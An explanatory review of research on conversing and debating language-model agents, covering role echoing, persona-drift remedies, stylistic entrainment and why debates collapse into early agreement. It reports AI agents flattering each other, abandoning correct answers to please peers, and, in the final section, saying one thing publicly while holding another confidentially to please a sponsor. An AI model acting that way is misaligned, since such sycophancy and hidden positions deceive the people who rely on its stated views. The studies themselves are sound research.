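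Echoing may also start late for a simpler reason. Agents usually confirm a booking near the end, and training data must contain many examples of polite staff confirming bookings but few of customers doing so. John Smith's agent slipped at that point. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could have the agents haggle for another twenty turns before they agree. If slips still came mostly at the confirmation, the stage of the deal would matter more than the length of the conversation.

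### What keeps an agent in its role

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three ways of describing the customer agent's role. The minimal prompt only named the role. The behavioural prompt added that the agent should act like someone who needs a room and is comparing offers. The identity-boundary prompt also told the agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Fuller descriptions modestly reduced echoing, though results for the OpenAI models were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations or more under all three prompts.

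A structured reply worked better. The agent had to fill in two fields, a short description of its role and then its message, and only the message went to the partner. Echoing fell to 9%, but this figure isn't comparable with the overall average because the researchers tested the method only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models, including the one that echoed most, couldn't reliably use tools with this reply format.

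Every few turns, the program also added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of the agent's previous message, but this failed. One customer's agent then wrote another message in the style of a hotel and copied the reminder underneath it, including the words "You are a customer agent". The agent wrote the reminder only after it had already slipped, whereas the structured reply puts the role immediately before the new message, where it can influence every word that follows. The position may explain the different results, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

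Li, Liu and colleagues tested repeating the whole system prompt before the partner's messages. They compared this with raising the prompt's share of the model's attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. If π is 0.1 and k is 0.5, the share rises to about 0.32, leaving less for all other text. The attention change worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. Both made the model somewhat worse at a general knowledge test. Extra attention would probably strengthen any instruction, so the improvement doesn't show that fading attention caused the problem.

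*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes another approach, rewarding a model during training for staying in character over many turns, and reports that this cut inconsistency by more than 55%. The paper also says it is still unclear whether reminders work better in response to signs of drift or on a fixed schedule.

Lu and colleagues intervene in the activations themselves. At each step, their program replaces the activation h with

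h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, h·v the model's position along it and τ the lowest position allowed. Above τ nothing changes, and below it the formula pushes the model back towards the assistant end. This could help with a chatbot that is drifting into mysticism. For a customer's agent it might be exactly the wrong correction, because that agent's job is to avoid sounding like the assistant.

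## How far do conversing models pull each other's style and opinions?

An agent can keep its role and still start to write like its partner. Linguists call it entrainment when people who talk to each other become more alike in wording, grammar or tone. Entrainment between agents affects the loop gain, because an exaggeration can only grow if each agent picks up some of it from the other.

### Grammar and word choice

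The best-controlled evidence concerns grammar. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) had copies of GPT-4o discuss what makes a day good. They used 17 system prompts to give the agents different styles, such as poetic, hesitant or analytical, and paired every style with every other. A parser then broke the sentences into grammatical rules, for instance that a noun phrase can consist of an article, an adjective and a noun.

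The researchers took grammar rules that a GPT-4o agent used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether its partner had used them in the first half. Since common rules appear in any conversation, they also checked the first half of an unrelated conversation on the same topic. A rule was more likely to appear in the partner's messages. For a rule of average frequency, the odds were about 1.22 times as high (e^0.198, where 0.198 is the regression coefficient). The same method gave 1.26 for 650 telephone calls between people. GPT-4o therefore adapts its grammar to its partner only slightly, about as much as people do.

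In a follow-up experiment with 506 conversations, the grammar of a reassuring agent and an analytical one grew more alike throughout the conversations, fastest at the beginning. The experiment had no comparison with unrelated conversations, so both agents may simply have been returning to GPT-4o's usual style.

With people, chatbots do more of the adapting. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations as

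convergence = P(reply has a feature, given that the message had it) − P(reply has the feature).

If a chatbot uses a negation in half of its replies overall but in 70% of its replies to messages with a negation, its convergence is 0.2. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 and its users 0.035. The gap was wider for nouns (0.442 and 0.141), but a shared subject inflates those figures, because an answer to a question about a story will probably contain the word "story". Convergence showed no consistent trend over conversations of up to ten exchanges. Blevins points out that two speakers can still grow more and more alike while convergence stays constant, since small adjustments add up.

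This matching doesn't seem to depend on training to please people. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, replaced one speaker's lines in existing dialogues with lines written by Gemma and Llama models. The versions that had only been pre-trained generally matched the preceding message more closely than the instruction-tuned versions did, except in repeating names. That suggests the models match their partners mainly because they continue the text they are given.

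In the experiment by Maiti and colleagues, two pre-trained models without instructions usually fell into repetition, and their messages became almost identical. The setup made this easy because the researchers limited each message to 50 tokens (the fragments a model writes one at a time). Messages often broke off in mid-sentence, and the other model continued them. Each model read only that short text, so once a phrase began to repeat, there was little else to continue. Repetition set in whether the opening sentence came from a novel, a news report or a scientific paper. The conversations that avoided it sometimes jumped to lists or computer code. The researchers suggest that longer messages might change the pattern, but they didn't test this.

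### Debates as paths through space

Ko and Geiping studied longer messages and several kinds of similarity. Their debates ran for 20 turns, in self-play or mixed-play, and each opened with a neutral remark about a topic such as school uniforms or the death penalty. The system prompts described a lively online forum and presented each agent's assigned side as something it "intrinsically" believed.

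To compare messages, the researchers used SBERT, a program that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A message about uniforms will resemble other messages about uniforms whoever wrote it, so they subtracted the average for the topic:

x = e − (average of e over all messages on that topic),

where e is the original vector. What remains reflects how a message differs from others on its topic. A model's endpoint on a topic is the vector of its final message.

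Ko and Geiping call the region around a model's self-play endpoints its basin, by analogy with a physical system that settles into a stable state. They measure how distinct it is with

basin separation = D ÷ W,

where W is the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre, and D is the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take the fact that every score exceeds 1 as evidence of separate basins.

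But the score, D ÷ W, can never be below 1, because D equals W plus the average squared distance of the other model's endpoints from the first model's centre. The researchers also report the score minus 1, which is more informative. It is 3.08 for Gemini Flash, a little above 1 for Qwen 3.5, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and below 1 for Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. On this measure, Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer to the centre of each of the last four models' endpoints than that model's own endpoints were. The basins therefore overlap a good deal. The endpoints still group by model more than expected by chance, but only weakly, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

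Two checks support the claim that models have their own endpoints. When both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", their paths again started together and then separated by model, so the assigned sides did not create the pattern. Ko and Geiping also repeated some self-play debates with three random seeds, which vary the randomness in the models' word choices, and the paths ended in similar regions.

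### Who moves towards whom

Now let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on one topic, and m_A and m_B their endpoints when they debate each other. Partnerward pull measures how far A has moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to B's:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) ÷ |s_B − s_A|².

The dot stands for the dot product, which here picks out the part of A's movement that lies in B's direction. A pull of 0 means that A has made no progress towards B's endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it has gone the whole distance. Two more measures describe the pair:

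contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| ÷ |s_A − s_B|

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose A ends at (0, 0) in self-play and B ends at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 3) and B at (5, −1). A has moved 2 of the 10 units towards B, a pull of 0.2, and B has moved 5 units towards A, a pull of 0.5, so A's dominance over B is 0.3. The models are now 5 units apart instead of 10, a contraction of 50%. The contraction would have been 70% if both had stayed on the line between them, but A also moved 3 units to one side and B moved 1 unit to the other.

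In the real debates, the average contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6%, so most of the distance between the models remained. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged most (68.0%), while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play (−1.3%). These figures compare endpoints topic by topic. When Ko and Geiping first averaged each model's endpoints over all topics, the contraction rose to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings.

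The table shows the average pull on each model and, for reasons explained below, how widely its self-play endpoints were scattered (W).

| Model | Pull towards partner | Scatter of self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
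| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners moved a lot. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51, Gemini Flash by 0.48 and Grok by 0.26. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 nano looks the most malleable, but it debated only GPT-4o mini.

### Which habits pass over

Ko and Geiping had an LLM judge score each message for traits such as flattery, agreement and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself), because a movement in a 384-dimensional space doesn't show what changed in the text. They calculated a model's influence as its partners' average score when debating it minus their average score in self-play.

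| Influencing model | Partners' meta-commentary | Partners' flattery | Partners' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Nemotron | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.17 |

Claude Haiku stands out for leading other models to comment on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, it asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite readily accepted this warning against easy agreement, praising it as a "critical metacognitive insight", and began to reflect on the conversation too.

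When Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they ended up thanking each other and calling each other's commitment or thoughtfulness inspiring. The praise became formulaic and the arguments stopped, so the two were reinforcing each other's flattery without making larger claims about uniforms. Over the course of the debates, Gemini Flash Lite's flattery score rose from 0.34 to 0.54, while Claude Haiku's fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Haiku may therefore be a useful partner for limiting flattery.

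Some of the similarity doesn't depend on the particular partner. Across the conversations, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and the share of rebuttals fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The models also used a smaller vocabulary as the debates went on. With GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, the overlap between consecutive turns levelled off at roughly 0.67–0.85 (on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same order), while with Grok and Claude it reached about 0.2. These agents had instructions and could read the whole conversation, so models also reuse wording outside the short messages that Maiti and colleagues studied.

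### Opinions don't simply follow style

After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each agent how far it agreed with six statements about the topic, from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle whichever side they were given, and GPT sometimes became more supportive of a proposal it was supposed to oppose. Grok kept its strong position throughout. Its messages grew more similar to the other side's in the vector space, but the two agents' stated opinions stayed far apart.

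The other models may have softened for reasons other than their partner's influence. In the opinion experiments by Brockers and colleagues, a model's own default usually influenced it more than its partner did, and most models in Ko and Geiping's debates may also have been drifting back to their defaults. Grok's firmness is also hard to interpret, because the view it was supposed to hold remained in its system prompt. Asking the agents to judge whether each statement was correct, instead of giving their own stance, produced very similar results. A pair also has no majority to add pressure, as a larger group could.

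### Influence or a shared subject?

Two texts can have similar vectors because one writer influenced the other, or because both are about the same thing in the same register. Subtracting the topic average removes what all messages about school uniforms have in common, but not what two agents share because their debate has turned to the cost of uniforms. The two mixed-play endpoints come from a single conversation, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones, so some contraction would appear even if neither model changed its style.

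One control is to form false pairs by matching A's final message with B's final message from a different debate on the same topic. Kandra and colleagues made this kind of comparison for grammar, and real partners were still more alike than false pairs. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) used false pairs for reference games, in which one participant describes an item so that the other can pick it out. Reuse of wording between real partners rose early, peaked in rounds 7–10 and faded by round 50. Reuse in false pairs followed a similar but lower curve, and the gap was modest even in the middle rounds. Most of the likeness between these agents came from a shared style rather than from anything they worked out together.

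A statistical problem affects the pull figures. A model's final message varies by chance from one run to the next, and this alone can look like movement towards the partner. Suppose that A typically ends at (0, 0), but that its recorded self-play run happened to end at (0, 5), with B's at (10, 0). If A then debated itself again and ended at (0, 0), the formula would give

(0, −5) · (10, −5) ÷ 125 = 0.2,

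a pull of 0.2 towards a partner that took no part. An endpoint of (0, −5) in the recorded run would have given the same result. In 384 dimensions nearly all chance variation is sideways like this, so the more a model's endpoints vary by chance, the more malleable it looks.

The scatter in the table is a rough guide to this, although it also includes real differences between topics. GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron have the most scattered endpoints and the highest pulls, so part of their apparent malleability may be an artefact. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash don't fit this pattern. Haiku has the lowest pull, though its endpoints are about as scattered as Grok's, and Gemini Flash has one of the highest pulls despite having the least scattered endpoints. Chance variation can't easily explain that contrast, so Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash is one of the more credible results. Applying the pull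 formula to the repeated self-play debates would show how large the artefact is.

A different embedding program ranked the pairs by contraction in broadly the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of SBERT. But that program, like SBERT, would give similar vectors to texts about the same thing.

The traits provide evidence that doesn't rely on vectors. Meta-commentary is a doubtful case, because an agent can hardly answer a remark about the conversation without making one too. Formatting is more convincing. In one of Ko and Geiping's examples, a model paired with Claude Haiku began to use more bold type. Neither the topic nor politeness calls for bold type, so the model probably picked up the habit from Haiku. But Ko and Geiping chose this example as an illustration and don't report how common such borrowing is.

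### A longer run, a new partner, an interruption

Twenty turns may be too few to show where a conversation settles, because the messages were still moving away from the opening topic at the end. If self-play drew every conversation towards one kind of ending, a model's messages on different topics should also have become more alike. By the final turn, their scatter had shrunk for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen but grown for the other five models. Ko and Geiping conclude that the basins are broad. A run of 100 turns would show whether the scatter stops growing and whether the pull on Claude Haiku rises above 0.27.

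Replacing one of the models halfway through a conversation would show whether its influence on the other depends on its presence. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write all but the last of an assistant's messages and another write the last. They compared the second model's score with its score when it had written all the messages itself. On a test of accumulating instructions, GPT-5-nano did 13 percentage points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano's. When asked questions about a story, the second model sometimes stuck to earlier answers even though the story was still in its context.

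Khraishi and colleagues explained about 70% of the variation between pairs by adding two numbers, one for how much the first model's text helps or harms the models that follow it and one for how the second model handles text it didn't write. The first number was fairly consistent across the two tests (correlation about 0.6), but the second was not (about 0.2). A model that seems easily swayed in debates may therefore be less so in other work.

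In that experiment, the new model inherited messages labelled as its own. To test the effect of a new partner, an experimenter could replace Claude Haiku with GPT-4o mini halfway through a debate with Gemini. The experimenter could use the procedure from *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which gives the new model the full visible history and does not announce the change. If Gemini soon stopped commenting on the conversation, Haiku's influence would have depended on its latest messages. If Gemini continued, the influence would have come from text already in the context. GPT-4o mini might also continue in Haiku's style after reading Haiku's messages as its own, so the experimenter should repeat the test with those messages rewritten in a neutral style.

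A human interruption would test whether a conversation has reached an attractor. A physical system has an attractor if it returns to the same state after a small disturbance. A person could interrupt an exchange of thanks with one question about what school uniforms cost, and then leave. If the agents discussed the cost for a few turns and went back to thanking each other, the exchange of thanks would count as an attractor. If they kept arguing about money, the thanks were only where that one conversation happened to end up.

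## Why do debating agents agree too early?

Ko and Geiping's debates were about topics with no right answer, such as school uniforms, so it did little harm if two agents drifted toward agreement. Developers also use debate for questions that do have a right answer, such as problems in mathematics or physics, where an agent that gives in to its partner may have been the only one that was right.

### The usual protocol

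Most of this work goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which Du and colleagues posted in 2023. In their protocol, each agent first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. Each agent then reads what the others wrote and answers again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Researchers hoped that debate would gradually remove wrong answers, because agents would make different mistakes and notice the flaws in each other's reasoning. With the models of the time, debate did score higher than a single answer. But it also gives each agent several attempts and ends with a vote, and either could raise the score without any exchange of arguments.

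### Counting failed debates

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured how often a debate wastes a right answer. They had two or three agents, running on Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU Pro, a harder test of academic subjects. The researchers picked out the questions on which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one of them had the right answer. Within this group, the disagreement collapse rate is

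(questions that did not end with every agent giving the right answer) ÷ (all questions in the group).

If 100 questions start out split in this way and 38 end in correct agreement, the rate is 62%, about the same as for two copies of Llama on MMLU Pro.

The other 62 questions include debates that ended in agreement on a wrong answer and debates that were still split after five rounds. A debate therefore counts as a collapse even when one agent defends the right answer to the end against a stubborn partner and nobody agrees too early. For comparison, if one of the two agents always gave in and chance decided which, half of the debates that began with one right answer would end in correct agreement, and the rate would be 50%.

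| Agents | Test | Best single agent | Debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen and Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80.4% |
| Two Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Three Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | MMLU Pro | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% |

Two copies of Llama did worse on CommonsenseQA than one, and when they started out split, debate rarely led them to agree on the right answer. On MMLU Pro, the mixed group of three did 6.5 percentage points better than the best single agent. Mixing models contributed little, since three copies of Qwen came within 0.9 points of the mixed group, or nine questions out of 1,000. Having a third agent mattered more, because two right agents can then outvote a mistaken one even if none of them changes its mind. Yao and colleagues didn't compare debate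 with three agents who vote without talking, so we can't tell from their table how much the talking added.

A high collapse rate can also go with a small loss of accuracy, because the rate excludes most questions. In the two-agent debates on MMLU Pro, there were about 10% of questions on which one agent started out right and the other wrong, and they failed to agree on the right answer. If that is a share of all questions, a collapse rate of 62% implies that the agents started out split in this way on only about 16% of them.

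Yao and colleagues blame the collapses on sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself, and compared this with how often the agent gave up a right answer. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. Some of this correlation comes from how they measured sycophancy. They instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and an agent that gives up a right answer has often done that. The ratings were lowest in the first round and rose later, and the researchers recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

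The prompt may have contributed too. It presented the other agents' solutions as "additional advice", which suggests that an agent should use them.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts to vary sycophancy directly. The level 1 prompt, at the "troublemaker" end, instructs the agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The level 8 prompt, at the "peacemaker" end, instructs it to please the other agents even if that means departing from the facts. These names exaggerate the contrast, since a troublemaker isn't told to object to claims it considers right.

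The researchers tried every combination of levels, including agents with no such prompt. Two peacemakers usually did badly. In the debates between Qwen and Llama on MMLU Pro, the best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart, the widest gap they found.

"Peacemaker or Troublemaker" concludes that groups should mix peacemakers and troublemakers. This is plausible, because an agent that never yields can't accept a correction, but the paper's results only partly support it. When one Llama and two Qwen agents debated CommonsenseQA questions, the best combination was one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But when one Qwen agent debated one Llama agent, it was best for both to be troublemakers.

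For two copies of Qwen, the prompts hardly mattered. The best combination scored 83.87%, against 83.62% without any special prompt, a difference of three questions out of 1,221. Picking the best of 45 combinations, or of 81 when the models differ, also favours combinations that did well by chance. Even the best two-agent combinations on CommonsenseQA scored below the 85.5% that Qwen achieved alone.

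### Ten copies, with and without conversation

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) isolated the effect of conversation in groups of ten identical agents running on small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). In the debate condition, each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine. In a second condition, agents revised twice without seeing any other agent's answer. In a third, they read explanations of unrelated problems before revising. Every condition ended with a vote.

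GSM-Hard is a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a set of multiple-choice questions in college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Model | Test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
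| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate does not seem to explain why Qwen's score on GSM-Hard more than doubles between the first two columns of results. Agents that never talked to each other did slightly better than the debating agents, and so did agents that read explanations of other problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated explanations may have helped a little by showing useful ways to calculate.

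Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, by the paper's count, mainly because every agent had to read nine explanations in each round. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent with room to work carefully and check its work scored 66.7% with about 600 tokens per question, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401.

These results are stronger evidence that debate failed to help than that it did harm. The MMLU-Hard figures come from three runs on 100 questions. Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% with debate and 68%, 64% and 68% when revising alone, so debate was ahead in one run. With more randomness in the agents' word choices, debate led by 61.7% to 60.0%, a gap that could easily be chance.

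The clear exception is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debate was worse than one agent answering once. An agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Ministral solved 100 cases by revising alone but not by debating, and in 56 of them a majority of the agents had been right before the debate began. But Ministral's agents agreed less after debate (42%) than after revising alone (55%), so they seem to have been confused by all the text instead of following a majority.

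The effects of a technical limit can also look like bad reasoning. In the MMLU-Hard debates, Ministral agents at first had only 350 tokens per message, and 82% of their final answers were unreadable, mostly because they ran out of tokens. The debate scored 40.7%, and a higher limit raised this to 62.0%.

### How much of the agreement comes from talking?

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer, which they treat as a measure of sycophancy. This figure, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, appears to count every agent whose answer matched the majority's, including those that held it from the start. Before any discussion, an average of 87.2% of the agents already agreed on the most common answer. Agreement rose to 90.1% after debate and fell to 81.7% when the agents revised alone, so the conversation raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, far less than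 85.

Agents had more room to influence each other on GSM-Hard, where Qwen's agents started at 58% agreement. They reached 84% after debate, compared with 73% when they revised alone. Seeing fewer agents reduced conformity only slightly. When each agent saw only two of the other nine, 69% matched the majority, compared with 73% when each saw all nine.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measure how often the vote discards a right answer, by subtracting the group's score from the share of questions that at least one agent got right. The gap was largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent was right on 53.0% of questions but the group was right on only 20.7%. When the agents revised their answers alone, the gap was smaller (about 19 points instead of 32), so the conversation plausibly widened it.

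On MMLU-Hard, the comparison is reversed. The vote discarded right answers on 13.7% of questions after Qwen's debates and on 21.0% when its agents had revised alone. For Llama, the figures were 24.3% and 41.7%. Voting in general can discard right answers, and debate reduced this partly by leaving fewer dissenting answers to discard. The measure is also a poor guide to what a group knows on multiple-choice questions, because if ten agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

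### Why copies follow the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain theoretically why a debate between similar models may achieve little. In their framework, an agent treats the other agents' answers as evidence about the question. They prove that the debate converges to the majority opinion when the models or their answers are similar enough.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten copies of a model answer a question with two options, and six of them are wrong. Each agent considers its own answer three times as likely as the alternative, and each answer it reads doubles the odds in favour of that answer. A right agent reads three answers that support its own and six that don't, so its odds change from 3 to

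3 × 2³ ÷ 2⁶ = 0.375,

and it switches. A wrong agent reads five answers on its side and four against, so its odds rise to 6 and it stays. After one round, all ten are wrong. If six agents had been right at the start, all ten would have ended up right. In both cases the vote gives the same result as it would have given before the debate, but now it is unanimous.

The agents mistakenly treat the answers of nine copies as independent evidence, much as the user in Chandra and colleagues' model treats a flattering chatbot's replies as new evidence. If the majority answer comes from a misconception the copies share, debate will spread that misconception.

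Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ask in *Debate or Vote* whether the gains attributed to debate come from the vote alone. Voting can help without any conversation. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time on questions with two options, the majority is right in

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of cases, and with eleven such agents it is right about 75% of the time. In experiments on seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate.

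In one mathematical model, agents shift their beliefs towards the answers they read. They move towards wrong answers as readily as towards right ones, so individual debates can go either way, but the shifts cancel out on average. An agent's expected belief in the right answer is therefore the same after a round as before it, a property that makes the process a martingale.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's figures allow a rough check. If a is the share of agents that are right, r the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer, and v the share of right agents that switch away from it, then a round changes a by

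(1 − a) × r − a × v.

For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, 18.9% of wrong agents switched to the right answer (r) and 12.9% of right agents switched to a wrong one (v). Bertalanič and Fortuna call this exchange constructive because r is larger, and they blame the vote for the group's poor result. But about 60% of the agents were right to begin with, so v applied to more agents than r did. The net change in accuracy is 0.4 × 18.9 − 0.6 × 12.9, or about −0.2 percentage points, which is almost exactly the lack of change that Choi and colleagues predict.

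Their data also suggest how debate can hurt a group even when it helps its members. The table compares the average agent with the group's vote.

| Model and test | Average agent after debate | Vote after debate | Average agent after revising alone | Vote after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
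| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% |

In three of these four cases, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after revising alone, but the group's vote was less accurate. The vote added only 1 to 3 points to the average agent's score after debate, compared with 4 to 9 points when the agents had worked separately, because debating agents had already copied one another. Ministral fits this pattern on GSM-Hard but not on MMLU-Hard, where the vote added slightly more after debate. Early agreement can therefore make a group's vote less accurate even if the agents move towards the right answer as often as away from it, because a vote works best when the voters err independently.

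### When debate does help

The standstill that Choi and colleagues describe depends on the assumption that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. A model that can recognise a good argument should be able to do better. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a version of Qwen3 8B that reasons at length before it answers. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 85% as a single agent, 86% when ten copies voted without talking, 87% after revising alone and 90% after debate. In the first round of debate, 3.3% of agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and 0.6% moved from a right one to a wrong one.

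That is the effect Du and colleagues hoped for, although the evidence comes from only 100 questions. On GSM-Hard, the same model scored slightly lower after debate (72%) than after a vote without conversation (73%).

Model size alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent early agreement. In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 96.5% of agents ended up with the same answer, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for revising alone.

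Combining different models in one group is the most popular remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna put five Llama and five Ministral agents in one group. After debate, the group scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for the groups with a single model. The mixed group scored 50.0% when its agents revised their answers alone, so the two models evidently gained something from talking to each other. On MMLU-Hard, however, the mixed group scored 48.0%, compared with 62.0% for Ministral by itself. A mixture of Qwen and Llama did worse than Qwen alone on both tests. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions.

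A strong model can also do worse in a group with weaker ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy from round to round even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents gave up right answers for ones their peers preferred.

Adding a judge helped more consistently in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. The judge, which ran on Qwen3, read the debate and had to pick one of the agents' answers. With a judge, the score of Qwen and Llama rose from 81.0% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 65.8% to 72.3% on MMLU Pro. The collapse rate also fell, but that comparison is misleading because a judge that has to choose can't leave a debate split.

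On CommonsenseQA, the judge mainly restored accuracy lost in the debate, since Qwen alone scored 85.5%. On MMLU Pro, debate with a judge scored nearly 6 points higher than one agent. Prompting the judge to be more or less sycophantic made little difference, perhaps because it can't agree with both agents when they disagree with each other.

Developers can also sustain disagreement by assigning an agent to dissent, but Bertalanič and Fortuna worry that a forced critic will attack right answers too. They didn't test this, and neither does the "troublemaker" prompt, which calls for accuracy rather than opposition. Estornell and Liu, as well as Choi and colleagues, propose more targeted changes, such as removing near-duplicate answers before the agents read them, or making agents more likely to accept a correction than to abandon a right answer.

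### Do the agents really agree?

All of these accuracy tests used models much weaker than the best of 2026. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) used stronger ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in debates without a right answer. The experiment tested whether an agent that agrees in public gives the same answer in private.

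Two agents running on the same model played people with different responsibilities who had to make a decision, such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit a manuscript. In each of five rounds, each agent wrote a public message and a confidential response that its partner would never see. The prompts had no instruction to agree or to win, but some versions gave one agent a reason to please the other, for instance that the other had sponsored its promotion.

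Without such a reason, the agents almost never agreed. For most models, the two public positions never matched in any of the five rounds, and the highest rate of agreement was 12%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. So conversation alone doesn't force agents to converge when their roles give them grounds to differ. The agent's public position differed from its confidential one in only 2.8% of rounds.

That figure rose to 39.9% when the agent had a reason to please its partner, though the models varied widely. The table gives figures for the version in which pleasing the partner would bring a future benefit or avoid a future harm.

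| Model | Public position matched the partner's | Confidential position matched the partner's | Public and confidential positions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |

In one debate about a promotion, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began by opposing the candidate both publicly and confidentially. After reading its partner's first message, it supported the promotion in public for the rest of the debate. Its confidential responses, which the partner could not see, still opposed it, and in the last round the agent explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

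In another debate, an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 endorsed the climate bill in its first public message but opposed it in its confidential response. That agent always spoke first, so the background in its prompt was enough to produce the endorsement before its partner had written anything.

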